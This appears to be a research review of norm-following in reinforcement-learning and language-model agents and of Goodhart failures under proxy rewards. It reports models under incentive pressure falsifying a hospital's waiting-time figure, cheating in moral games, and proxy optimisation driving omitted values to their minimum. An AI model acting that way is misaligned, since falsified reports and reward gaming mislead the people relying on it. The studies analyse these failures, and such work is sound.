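P(a) ∝ P_agent(a) · P_advice(a).

Probabilities are never negative, so stronger advice for an action can only raise its share. Multiplying probabilities is the same as adding their logarithms, so the standard method adds, whereas GG-shaped multiplies. Some later agents with a similar purpose avoid the sign problem by subtracting a fixed penalty from the value of an action classified as immoral. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues) describes agents of this kind trained on text adventures.

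Training might correct some of these reversals, because the actor can learn a negative logit for a useful action whose classifier score is negative. This works only if the score has the same sign for every sentence the program might use for that action, since no fixed logit suits both positive and negative scores. Al Nahian and colleagues observed something like this in Superhero World, where GG-shaped ranked the same action high or low depending on which sentence the program had picked.

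Small scores cause a different problem by making the agent choose more randomly. Suppose the actor's logits are 4 for stamping and 0 for aid, which gives stamping a probability of 98%. If the classifier's difference is 0.1 for both actions, multiplying by it reduces the logits to 0.4 and 0, and stamping falls to 60%. The clerk would then help more people and stamp fewer forms, even though the classifier rated the two actions equally.

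This could account for part of GG-shaped's result in Clerk World. According to the caption to the graph of normative actions, the fall in task reward later in training did not come from an increase in those actions, so helping can't explain all of the lost score. Shuffling the classifier's scores among the actions and training again could test this explanation. If the agent still helped more than the baseline, the extra help would not be evidence that the classifier had guided it towards kindness.

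Al Nahian and colleagues suggest that designers can adjust how often GG-shaped tries normative actions by scaling the classifier's output. But for a given actor, multiplying every score by 10 multiplies every new logit by 10. The actions stay in the same order and the most likely one becomes more likely, so if that action is "stamp", the agent will help less.

### Errors in the scores

The paper lists the classifier's average scores for 36 actions across the three worlds. The selection below adds the difference between the two averages.

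| Action | Normative | Non-normative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take off gear | 0.354 | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| Help teammates | 0.363 | 0.200 | 0.163 |
| Take money | 0.360 | 0.205 | 0.155 |
| Avoid meeting | 0.359 | 0.211 | 0.148 |
| Make fun of others | 0.324 | 0.202 | 0.122 |
| Aid | 0.360 | 0.250 | 0.110 |
| Stamp | 0.361 | 0.271 | 0.090 |
| Join meeting | 0.334 | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Give money | 0.325 | 0.244 | 0.081 |
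| Shoot robbers | 0.324 | 0.289 | 0.035 |
| Prompt surrender | 0.309 | 0.294 | 0.015 |
| Beat informant | 0.266 | 0.290 | −0.024 |
| Go south | 0.279 | 0.365 | −0.086 |

Stamping a form scores about as high as giving aid, so even a weighted sum would have given the clerk almost as much normative reward for doing its job as for helping. Taking money scores above giving it, and avoiding the team meeting scores above joining it. "Shoot robbers" leans normative, slightly more than persuading them to surrender. Only five of the 36 actions lean non-normative on average: beating the informant and walking north, south, east and west.

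These scores are only a rough guide to what the agents received, because they are normalised and the agents used raw logits. The two scores for an action also don't add up to 1, as a pair of ordinary probabilities would. Based on these averages, GG-pos should have preferred shooting the robbers to taking a longer route that ends in their surrender, but it almost always acted peacefully. The raw scores may have ranked the two actions differently.

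Averages also hide how much the wording matters. The highest non-normative score for a "look" sentence was 0.424, above that of any sentence about shooting the robbers or beating the informant. Al Nahian and colleagues trained GG-mix separately with each of the three sets of sentences. In Superhero World, two of the sets produced an agent that strongly preferred the peaceful actions. With the remaining set, the classifier misclassified some actions, and the agent learned a mixture of peaceful and violent ones. The rooms, and therefore the length of the detour, were the same each time, as were the task rewards and the learning method. Rewording alone therefore greatly changed how the agent treated the informant and the robbers.

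### What else changed between the worlds

The study's most useful comparison is of the behavior of GG-pos and GG-mix across Superhero World and Clerk World. Both agents followed the norm in Superhero World, where the compliant act could also earn the task reward, but ignored it in Clerk World, where complying earned no task reward and meant giving up a form. This shows that an environment's structure affects whether agents comply. It doesn't show how much task reward an agent will give up to comply, because neither agent could earn anything by helping a customer.

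The worlds also differ in too many ways to compare how much task reward an agent gives up by following norms in each. Clerk World had a quarter as many training episodes as Playground World and half the maximum episode length. Its setting is also further from the comics, and its rewards follow a different pattern. All three worlds are tiny, with 12 locations in total by Hendrycks and colleagues' count, so it is hard to know whether the results would carry over to a larger game.

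In Playground World and Clerk World, Al Nahian and colleagues counted an available action as normative if it was not needed for the task and did not make the agent fail it. By that definition, making fun of a teammate is normative, and so is any pointless action. An agent that alternated between useful work and random commands would score about 50%, higher than the 40% that GG-pos and GG-shaped reached. The baseline's low score shows that it wasted few actions, not that it was inconsiderate.

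*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) holds the scene fixed and varies the information an agent receives. In each of its 550 simulated scenes, an agent can reach an everyday goal with or without breaking an unstated norm, such as using a crosswalk or waiting in a queue. Three language models served as planners: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. With no hint about norms, the planners reached the goal in 67.4% of trials and followed the norm in 24.7%.

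Naming the broad type of norm raised compliance, and stating the exact rule raised it further. As the hints became more explicit, fewer failures came from overlooking the norm, and a larger share of the remaining failures came from conflicts between norm and goal. These planners were prompted, not trained on two rewards, so the percentages don't carry over to agents like GG-pos. But the results show that a compliant route to the goal isn't enough if the agent doesn't recognise that a norm applies. A comparable test of the sacrifice a norm requires would keep one post office, reward the agent directly for helping, and change only the number of forms it forfeits each time.

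## How norm-following changes with its cost and with punishment

Researchers can produce a cost-response curve by holding the agent fixed, raising the cost of the normative act step by step, and recording how often the agent still performs it.

If an agent has found the best policy for a weighted sum, its curve is a cliff. Take the courier robot with w = 2 and vary how long the papers take to pick up:

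| Steps to pick up the papers | Task return lost | Weighted bonus | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 1.62 | Help |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.46 | Help |
| 3 | 1.78 | 1.31 | Walk past |
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.18 | Walk past |

The robot helps every time at two steps and never at three. With w = 3 it would also help at three steps, where the threshold weight is 2.71, but not at four. A gently sloping curve suggests another influence, such as random exploration or a poor estimate of the cost.

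The table assumes that the designers retrain the robot for each row. A robot trained only on two-step jobs has had no reason to learn to distinguish them from four-step jobs, so it might keep helping at any cost. Its flat curve would then reflect habit rather than commitment to the norm. To test a fixed agent fairly, researchers have to train it on a range of costs and let it find out the cost it faces each time.

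Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023), in *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, tested how norm-following changed in three agents as its cost rose. The method comes from animal research, in which experimenters raise the number of responses an animal must make for a reward from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and so on, and measure its motivation by the point where it gives up. Their human example is a charity volunteer who may be there only to impress a date. If the volunteer stops coming after the date moves to another site, impressing the date was fairly clearly the motive.

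### A tall agent, a short agent and a desert

In Mao and colleagues' simulated world, two agents eat fruit from trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach all the fruit, digests red and yellow fruit equally well, and can't tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It can't reach the trees or distinguish them from shrubs, and only 30% of its attempts to pick fruit from shrubs succeed. The tall agent can help the short one but never needs its help. Mao and colleagues count a helping event when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent then eats it.

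A strip of desert between the yellow fruit at the top of the map and the red fruit at the bottom makes agents give up more eating time to help. Nothing grows in the desert, so an agent can't eat while crossing it. When the desert's width is 0, the two kinds of fruit grow side by side.

The short agent is rewarded only by the fruit it can digest. The tall agent's reward has a second term:

r′_tall(t) = r_tall(t) − β · max(r̃_tall(t) − r̃_short(t), 0), with r̃(t) = 0.975 · r̃(t − 1) + r(t).

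Here r is the reward for eating, and r̃ is a running total in which older rewards fade by 2.5% per step. The tall agent receives a penalty whenever its r̃ is higher than the short agent's, a preference called advantageous inequity aversion. The penalty is a normative reward, and β is its weight. Agent A had β = 0.75, agent B 0.5 and agent C 0.25.

Mao and colleagues trained the agents in deserts of width 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15, then tested them at widths 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20. Most of the test widths fall between training widths, but 16, 18 and 20 are wider than any the agents had trained on. The agents have a memory, so they can adapt to the desert they are in without further changes to their networks.

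Agent A helped more than agent B as the desert widened, and agent C stopped helping once costs rose. This order is expected from the weights, but there was only one agent at each value of β, so some of the difference could be luck in training. The comparison between A and B also mixes how much an agent helps with how sharply its helping falls as costs rise. An agent that drops from 20 helping events to 10 is more sensitive to cost than one that drops from 8 to 6, even though it still helps more.

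It is also hard to say how much reward these agents gave up by helping. Suppose a fruit is worth 1 point, and ignore discounting. If the tall agent is ahead and stays ahead, each fruit it eats widens the gap by 1 point at once, by 0.975 on the next step, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.975) = 40. The penalty is then 40β, which is 10 points even for agent C, against 1 point for the fruit, so under the published formula an agent that is ahead gains by not eating. A trip across the desert lowers its task reward but may not lower its combined reward. It could also close the gap by standing still and helping nobody, and counts of helping events can't show whether any of the agents did that.

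Mao and colleagues decline to call agent A more moral. They propose that a more moral agent must be less sensitive to cost when the behaviour is morally relevant, but still respond sensibly to cost when the behaviour is morally neutral. They tested only the first criterion. An inflexible agent that crosses any desert for any purpose would also pass that test, and they think their agents would probably act the same if the short agent weren't there. A neutral comparison could place a slightly sweeter fruit across the same desert and find the width at which each agent stops fetching it. If agent A stopped fetching the fruit at a narrow width but kept helping across wider deserts, inflexibility would no longer be a good explanation.

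### When other agents set the price

Mao and colleagues set the width of the desert themselves, but in a group, the reward an agent loses by breaking a norm can depend on what the other agents have learned to do. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. They used populations of 12 agents, eight of which forage for berries in each 1,000-step episode. Berries come in 24 colours and are worth 4 points each. One colour is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one of these berries, further berries are worth only 1 point to that agent.

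Agents can also fire a punishing beam at each other. When the poisonous berry is taboo, an agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see the mark itself. Anyone who punishes a marked agent collects 35 points, which more than covers the 20 points it costs to fire:

| Target of the beam | Punisher | Target | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked agent | +15 | −35 | −20 |
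| Unmarked agent | −20 | −35 | −55 |

A taboo berry gives an agent 4 points, and a punishment takes away 35. If punishment follows at once, eating the berry lowers the agent's expected reward when it raises the chance of punishment by more than 4/35, or about 11 percentage points. Although the rule applies from the start of training, eating the berry hardly raises that chance until the other agents learn to target violators, because at first they fire at random and hit marked violators and unmarked agents alike.

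Avoiding the poison is in each agent's own long-term interest, even without punishment. If an agent would go on to eat 50 more berries, eating the poison loses it 150 points. But the loss starts 100 steps later, when the agent has eaten many other berries, and with a discount factor of 0.99 a point lost then counts for only 37% of a point lost now. Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Populations with the taboo did, and after the early learning they also earned more in total, even counting the points lost to punishment. Punishment adds a loss soon enough after the act for the agent to learn from it.

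The agents learned enforcement before compliance. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, then became better at hitting marked ones, and then ate fewer taboo berries. Across 15 populations with the taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). To check this without the rest of the group present, Köster and colleagues put copies of agents from different points in training, one at a time, into a room containing only a berry or a marked agent. Here too, populations that were readier to punish early in training were better at avoiding the poisonous berry later (r = −0.86). Both results are correlations between populations, so a factor that speeds up learning in general could contribute to them.

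In a third version of the game, a harmless berry was taboo as well. Köster and colleagues call this a silly rule, since obeying it benefits nobody and the group loses 20 points each time an agent enforces it. They divided training into ten periods, and in the fourth, fifth and sixth, populations with the silly rule earned more than those with the important rule alone. The difference in the sixth period is not significant after correction for ten comparisons. They attribute the higher earnings to practice at enforcement. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second taboo gives agents more chances to learn it, and better enforcement then teaches everyone to avoid the poisonous berry sooner.

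*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, varied the setting. The silly rule tended to help more when more agents shared the map and when more kinds of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify. None of these trends was steady. For example, the benefit was greatest with eight players, not the maximum of ten. By the end of training, the silly rule no longer raised the group's total, though it still reduced poisoning. It also seemed to make enforcement more stable, since some populations with only the important rule went back to punishing unmarked agents and none with both rules did.

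The researchers added the 35-point reward for hitting a marked agent, so the study doesn't explain why anyone would enforce a norm without a reward. Without it, a punisher loses 20 points, and any benefit goes mostly to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gives language-model agents a version of this problem. In each round, they choose between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't, and sanctioning reduces the enforcer's own payoff.

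Punishment also has to target the right agents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares language models with people in a game where players contribute to a common pool and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the language models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, depending on model size. The models tended to punish the wrong players, so free riders had as little reason to change as Köster's agents did while the beams were still being fired at random.

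### Language models under conflicting incentives

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested nine language models in MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games where the moral choice has a lower payoff. The models were not trained on a combined reward. The payoffs appear only in the prompt, which gives the agent no explicit goal, so the results don't correspond to a weight w and there is no best policy to compare them with.

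One game is a prisoner's dilemma. In one of its stories, two companies sell a household cleaner as environmentally safe, and each month either can secretly switch to a cheaper, harmful formula. If both stay honest, they split 88 customers equally, with 44 each. If only one cheats, it gets 66 and its rival gets 22. If both cheat, a scandal shrinks the market to 60 customers, or 30 each. A company therefore gains 22 customers by cheating if its rival is honest, and 8 if its rival also cheats.

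The other is a public goods game. Each agent decides how much of a required sum to pay into a pool, which the two then share equally. An agent that pays in 93 while its partner pays nothing gets back 46.5, so each unit paid in costs it half a unit. Normally the pool in such a game grows before the players share it, so everyone gains if everyone pays. In the example prompts the pool doesn't grow, so paying in only moves money to the other player, and any reason to do it has to come from the story.

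Besides the cleaner, the stories concern a contract to report earnings truthfully to a business partner and the protection of users' privacy. A neutral version has no moral story. The opponent either always cooperates or always defects, and in half the set-ups an agent whose payoff falls below 20 goes bankrupt. That makes 32 set-ups, with five runs of each. The morality score is the share of rounds in which the agent cooperates or, in the public goods game, the share of the sum that it pays in:

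| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% |

Backmann and colleagues found that every model cooperated more when the game had a moral story, but none did so consistently. The more moral models also earned less, but the way the study measured earnings made this almost inevitable. It compared each payoff with the best and worst the agent could have had in that round, and in both games the fully moral choice always has the lowest payoff.

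The risk of bankruptcy lowered every model's score. In the prisoner's dilemma with a cooperative rival, Claude 3.7 Sonnet respected users' privacy in every round without the risk and in 1.7% of rounds with it. An honest company facing an honest rival still gets half the market, so it was in danger only if the market fell below 40 or the rival began to cheat, and this rival never cheated. In the public goods version of the cleaner story, the risk reduced DeepSeek-R1's contributions to a cooperative partner from 88.4% to 5.8%. But when it had signed a contract, it paid a cooperative partner in full with or without the risk.

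The opponent's conduct also mattered, though not always in the same direction. In the prisoner's dilemma without bankruptcy, GPT-4o kept the contract in every round with an honest partner and in 6.7% of rounds with a dishonest one. In the privacy story, it cooperated more with a dishonest rival (75%) than with an honest one (40%). The spread reported with the 40% average is what two fully cooperative runs and three fully uncooperative ones would give, so probably no single run had a cooperation rate near 40%.

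Most models scored highest in the contract story and lowest in the privacy one. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the relationship between the players matters, because they are partners under the contract and competitors in the other two stories. Harm to outsiders would not easily explain the order, since breaking the contract hurts only the partner.

### Raising the cost for newer models

All nine of those models are now old, and MoralSim doesn't vary the cost of following a norm in steps. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compares matched scenarios with and without an incentive to break a norm. In one scenario, a hospital administrator can save three jobs, including their own, by reporting an average waiting time shorter than the true one. The model first judges as an observer which option is right, then acts as the administrator in a separate call. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct,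 a small open model, judged the honest figure to be right but entered the false one in 20 of 32 attempts.

The model acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that remained after a screening based on its own actions, more often than when the incentive was absent. Some other models showed no detectable gap. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed a gap, but Tulu 3, which a different laboratory trained from the same base model, did not. The training that turns a base model into an assistant can therefore change how it responds to pressure.

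An instruction can also change how models handle this trade-off. In *HarvestBench* (2026), models driving a simulated tractor can use extra fuel to avoid running over animals. Telling them that their evaluation would include moral conduct made every model kill fewer animals, but only with reasoning switched on. In the quoted reasoning, the models started from the scoring criterion and concluded that a moral agent would avoid the pig, so the 2 units of fuel were worth using. This is close to treating the norm as a second reward, although nobody had trained the models on one for this task.

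*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) comes much closer to a full cost-response curve. Two agents must each choose among options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which, and doing so incurs a query cost and means giving up a local reward of 0.35. If both agents query, warn each other and choose well, each gets 0.65 minus the query cost. Helping therefore stops being worthwhile for the pair when the query cost exceeds 0.30. For an agent whose partner will help regardless, the threshold is 0.15.

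OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol queried in 98.9% of cases at a cost of 0.15, 70.0% at 0.30 and 4.4% at 0.40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 went from 100% when queries were free to 45.6% at 0.30 and 13.3% at 0.40. Both models' query rates drop near the point where helping stops being worthwhile for the pair. Muse Spark 1.1 fell from 76.7% to 3.3% over the full range of costs, but its validly formatted answers also fell from 72.2% to 3.3%, so the drop is partly a failure to follow the game's rules. Anthropic's Fable 5 queried in 55.6% of cases when queries were free and in only 5.6% at 0.15.

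In a second experiment, Malenfant scripted the partner so that a query always led to success, and varied the agent's share α of the team's reward. A query then raises the agent's own payoff only when α exceeds 0.35 plus the query cost. Sol followed this threshold almost exactly, never querying just below it and always querying just above it, much like the courier robot. Opus 4.8 queried in 46.3% of the decisions where doing so lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 in 97.9%, although both answered every question about the payoffs correctly. They sometimes said they were putting the other agent's safety first.

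Fable 5 stopped helping while the cost was still low in one experiment but helped at nearly any cost in the other, possibly because its queries achieved nothing in the first, where its team never succeeded at any cost, while the scripted partner in the second ensured that they worked. If so, a falling curve can mean that an agent expects its help to be of little use, or that it finds the cost too high.

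## When optimising an imperfect combination makes things worse

An agent that helps less when helping means giving up more task reward may be making the trade its designers want. Suppose late in training an agent's task return rises from 6 to 7 while its normative return falls from 2 to 0, and both rewards measure what they should. If the designers think a normative point is worth 0.3 task points, the true objective rises from 6.6 to 7. If they think it is worth a full task point, the true objective falls from 8 to 7, and the extra training has made the agent worse.

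Both policies may lie on the frontier, so the two returns alone aren't enough to tell whether this is an ordinary trade-off or a Goodhart failure. That depends on the true weight, which is how much a normative point is worth to the designers, and on why the agent moved. When designers retrain the courier at w = 2 instead of w = 1, it moves along its frontier because they have changed its objective. In a Goodhart failure, the agent moves because it gets better at optimising the same objective.

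### Rewards as directions

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why optimising a proxy can help at first and do harm later. It treats a reward R as a vector with one number for each action in each state. A policy's occupancy measure η is a vector of the same length, and the policy's expected return is the dot product of the two, J = η · R. The return therefore depends on how far η lies in the direction of R.

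The possible occupancy measures fill a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon. With |S| states and |A| actions, it has at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, while a reward has |S||A| entries. Part of a reward can therefore be perpendicular to the polytope, and that part adds the same amount to every policy's return. Karwowski and colleagues remove it by projecting each reward onto the polytope's space, then measure the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The two rewards give all policies the same ranking at 0 degrees and the reverse ranking at 180 degrees.

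Training on the proxy is then roughly steepest ascent, which means moving through the polytope in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the initial policy gives every action some chance of being chosen, the path first runs straight in the proxy's direction. During this part, the true reward also rises as long as the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees.

Eventually the path hits a wall of the polytope, where the agent has stopped taking some action in some state. The frequency of that action can't fall below zero, so the path turns and follows the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising.

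This can happen only if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the wall. A proxy close to the true reward is therefore less likely to cause a fall. More training makes a fall more likely, because the path hits more walls and tends to turn further away from the proxy's direction each time.

### A weight that is too low

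The simplest case is an environment with two states and two actions, where the occupancy measures fill a flat region. Suppose the task return runs along one axis of this region and the normative return along the other, and its corners are (0, 0), (7, 0), (4, 6) and (0, 8). The true weight is 1, but the designers train with w = 0.2, starting from a policy with returns of (1, 1):

| Stage of training | Task return | Normative return | Trained objective (w = 0.2) | True objective (w = 1) |
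|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Path hits a wall | 6 | 2 | 6.4 | 8 |
| End | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |

The wall runs from (4, 6) to (7, 0), and along it each extra point of task return lowers normative return by 2 points. At w = 0.2 the gain outweighs the loss, so the path turns towards (7, 0) and the true objective falls from 8 to 7.

The best policy for the true objective is at (4, 6), where the objective equals 10. The threshold weight between this corner and (7, 0) is 3/6 = 0.5. With w = 0.6, the path would have turned the other way at the wall and gone to (4, 6), and the true objective would have risen throughout. If the threshold had been 1.5, above both weights, training at 0.2 would also have led to the best policy for a true weight of 1.

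In this example, the two reward vectors are at right angles and equally long. The true objective is 45 degrees from the task reward and the trained objective is 11.3 degrees from it, so the error in the weight puts the two objectives 33.7 degrees apart. The angle may differ in a real environment, because it depends on what remains of each reward after the projection.

Suppose the courier's first step always takes it through a quiet ward, which costs it a normative point. Every policy loses that point, so the projection removes the penalty completely. If the building's owners add a second door, the same penalty distinguishes policies that avoid the ward from policies that don't, and it now has a length and a direction. Changes to the environment can therefore alter the angle even if the designers keep the same rewards and weights:

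| Task and normative rewards after projection | Angle between w = 0.2 and w = 1 |
|---|---|
| At right angles, equally long | 33.7° |
| At right angles, normative reward a tenth as long | 4.6° |
| 60° apart, equally long | 21.1° |
| 120° apart, equally long | 49.1° |

The same mistake produces the largest angle in the last row, where the two rewards pull against each other.

### How often the true reward fell

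To find out how common such falls are, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff along the bottom, trees, and environments with random transitions between up to 512 states. In each environment they drew two random rewards. They used one as the true reward and mixed in more and more of the other to produce ten proxies. They also varied the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.99 and the share of rewards that were zero.

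In this experiment, an algorithm computed the agents' policies directly, at levels of optimisation from nearly random to nearly the best for the proxy. Because the agents didn't learn by trial and error, the falls can't come from an agent learning one reward faster than another, which is a separate problem.

The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, counting any fall, however small. This figure also depends on how the researchers sampled their rewards. Designers don't choose proxies by mixing random numbers into the true reward, so their proxies could fail much more or less often.

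Because the first experiment varied many features at once, Karwowski and colleagues ran further tests that changed one feature at a time, using environments with random transitions. They measured each fall in true return as a fraction of the gap between the worst and best achievable true returns. The angle between proxy and true reward had the clearest effect. Larger angles were associated with bigger falls (r = 0.29) and earlier peaks in true reward (r = −0.34).

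Discounting had a small effect. On a fitted line, the average fall rose from about 0.3% of the gap at γ = 0 to 1% at γ = 1, but individual results varied so much that the correlation was only 0.07. Lowering γ would be a poor remedy, since it can also increase the reward an agent loses by taking a detour to follow a norm. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect of the number of actions surprisingly significant, but it was just as weak (r = −0.06), with slightly smaller falls when agents had more actions to choose from. The number of states made no detectable difference, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear in larger environments.

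### Stopping before the turn

If the designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, they can stop training before the true reward has a chance to fall. The rule is to stop at the first policy π for which

[J(π′) − J(π)] / ‖η′ − η‖ < sin(θ) · ‖R‖,

where π′ is the next policy in training, η and η′ are the two occupancy measures, J is the proxy return and R is the projected proxy reward. The left-hand side is the proxy return gained per unit of distance. It equals ‖R‖ while the path runs straight in the proxy's direction, and drops to cos(φ) · ‖R‖ when the path is φ degrees off. A true reward θ degrees away on the other side starts to fall when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is exactly when cos(φ) is less than sin(θ).

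In the example with w = 0.2, the direction along the wall is 74.7 degrees from the proxy. Adding the 33.7 degrees between the proxy and the true objective gives 108.4, so the rule stops training at (6, 2), where the true objective is 8, instead of letting it fall to 7.

The rule is pessimistic because it protects against every true reward within θ of the proxy. If the true weight had been 0.3 and the designers had still allowed for an error of 33.7 degrees, they would have stopped at the same point, with a true objective of 6.6, when further training would have given 7. The rule can stop training too early even when the designers know the angle exactly. With w = 0.6 and a true weight of 1, it stops at the wall with a true objective of 8.8, when further training would have raised it to 10.

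In the experiments of Karwowski and colleagues, early stopping prevented every fall but also gave up true reward. The average loss ranged from 10% in the environments with random transitions to 44% in the cliff grids. The median loss in the environments with random transitions was only about 0.1%, but every kind of environment had some runs that lost nearly all the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

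The guarantee also fails if the designers underestimate θ. They could estimate it by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour. Such judgements could also make stopping less wasteful, because when the rule requires a stop, the designers can collect more feedback, correct the proxy and continue training. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this process reaches the best policy for the true reward if the corrections keep shrinking the proxy's error towards zero.

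### Norms that nobody included

A weight of 0.2 at least keeps the norm in the objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens to things the designers care about but leave out altogether. It describes the world by a list of attributes. The designers want more of each, but the proxy includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on a shared, limited resource, and each has a lower bound.

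Their first theorem is that if optimisation of the proxy settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy. This would raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose also that revenue and engagement start at 3 each, diversity and well-being start at 6 each, and none can go below 0.

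Total utility starts at 18. If the system raises revenue and engagement together and cuts the other two attributes together, utility rises to its maximum of 20 when all four equal 5. The proxy can still rise from there, so optimisation continues until revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach 0, and total utility falls to 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that an attribute's minimum may be tolerable, so driving it there isn't always bad. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. The main condition is that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, a big enough change in any direction is either infeasible or undesirable. If this holds and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. This isn't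 guaranteed without compactness.

They propose two remedies. The first is an agent that leaves every attribute omitted from the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. Such an agent is hard to build because it would have to avoid disturbing many things that nobody has specified.

The other remedy is for the designers to keep updating the proxy. At each stage they include the attributes for which a little more of the resource would add the most utility, and they update the proxy again before that ranking changes. In the recommendation example, they would start with revenue and engagement and make the next update by the time all four attributes reach 5. This works only if the agent changes the world slowly enough for them to react and never wastes resources, so that it reduces an omitted attribute only when doing so frees resources for an included one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell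 prove that combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state, under further assumptions about the shapes of the utility and cost functions.

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, doubts that designers could carry this out. They would have to measure every attribute and its effect on utility to choose the right ones at each stage, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy. Neth thinks stopping when things get worse is more realistic, but even that is difficult if the harm appears late or could have another cause.

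Neth also argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, neither attribute can go below 0, and the proxy is x alone. Compactness holds, and optimising the proxy leads to about (4.25, 0), where utility is about 4.25. This lowers utility from a start at (3, 3), where it is 6, but raises it from a start at (2, 2), where it is 4. The condition is also too strict, since it excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, and proxies can do harm with those functions too.

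Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum, and that the starting state is better than any feasible state where that attribute is at its minimum. If both hold, optimising the proxy eventually leaves things worse than they were at the start. The starting point (3, 3) meets this condition, but (2, 2) doesn't.

### Proxies that leave nothing out

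Neth objects more broadly that the model covers only one way a proxy can go wrong, which is by omitting attributes. The designers might include every attribute but not know how much each matters, and so use x + y when the true objective is αx + βy. They might also reward something they don't care about because it usually accompanies something they do care about.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines trade-off proxies, which increase with every attribute that humans value but may exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. For example, humans might value 2a + b while the agent maximises a + 2b.

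How much value this mistake loses depends on which combinations of a and b are possible. If a and b can add up to at most 10, the agent chooses (0, 10), which is worth 10 to humans, half as much as the best choice, which is worth 20. If (a, b) must instead lie within a quarter-circle of radius 10, the agent's choice is worth 17.9, a fifth less than the best choice, which is worth 22.4.

Theorem 6.1 in their paper shows how bad the outcome can get. Let L(x) be the list of attribute values in world state x, and let f(x) = U(L(x)) be the state's value to humans, where U is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Let S, the set of feasible attribute lists, be bounded. Then there is an η-catastrophic trade-off proxy for f if and only if some optimising state s* has U(s*) ≤ η.

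An optimising state is a point on the frontier of S, where no attribute can rise without another falling. Points on the edge of S count even if S doesn't contain them. A proxy is η-catastrophic if optimising it without limit brings the expected human value down to η or below, whatever the starting distribution and the method of optimisation. Here η must be less than the highest value humans could get.

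For any point on the frontier, the proof constructs a proxy that increases with every attribute and has its only maximum at that point. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the worst frontier point for a true weight of 1 is (7, 0), which is worth 7. Some trade-off proxy must therefore lead there, and the one with w = 0.2 does. No trade-off proxy can lead to a worse point, because they all lead to the frontier.

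Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that runs a restaurant on a budget for ingredients. It is trained to increase both the number of meals served and overall customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Better ingredients make customers more satisfied but cost more, so the agent can serve fewer meals. The possible combinations form a region with a curved outer edge, and every point on that edge is an optimising state. By the theorem, the point on the edge that humans value least is the best point for some trade-off proxy. This holds even if that point is at the far end, where the agent completely sacrifices satisfaction to serve more meals, although its objective increases with satisfaction.

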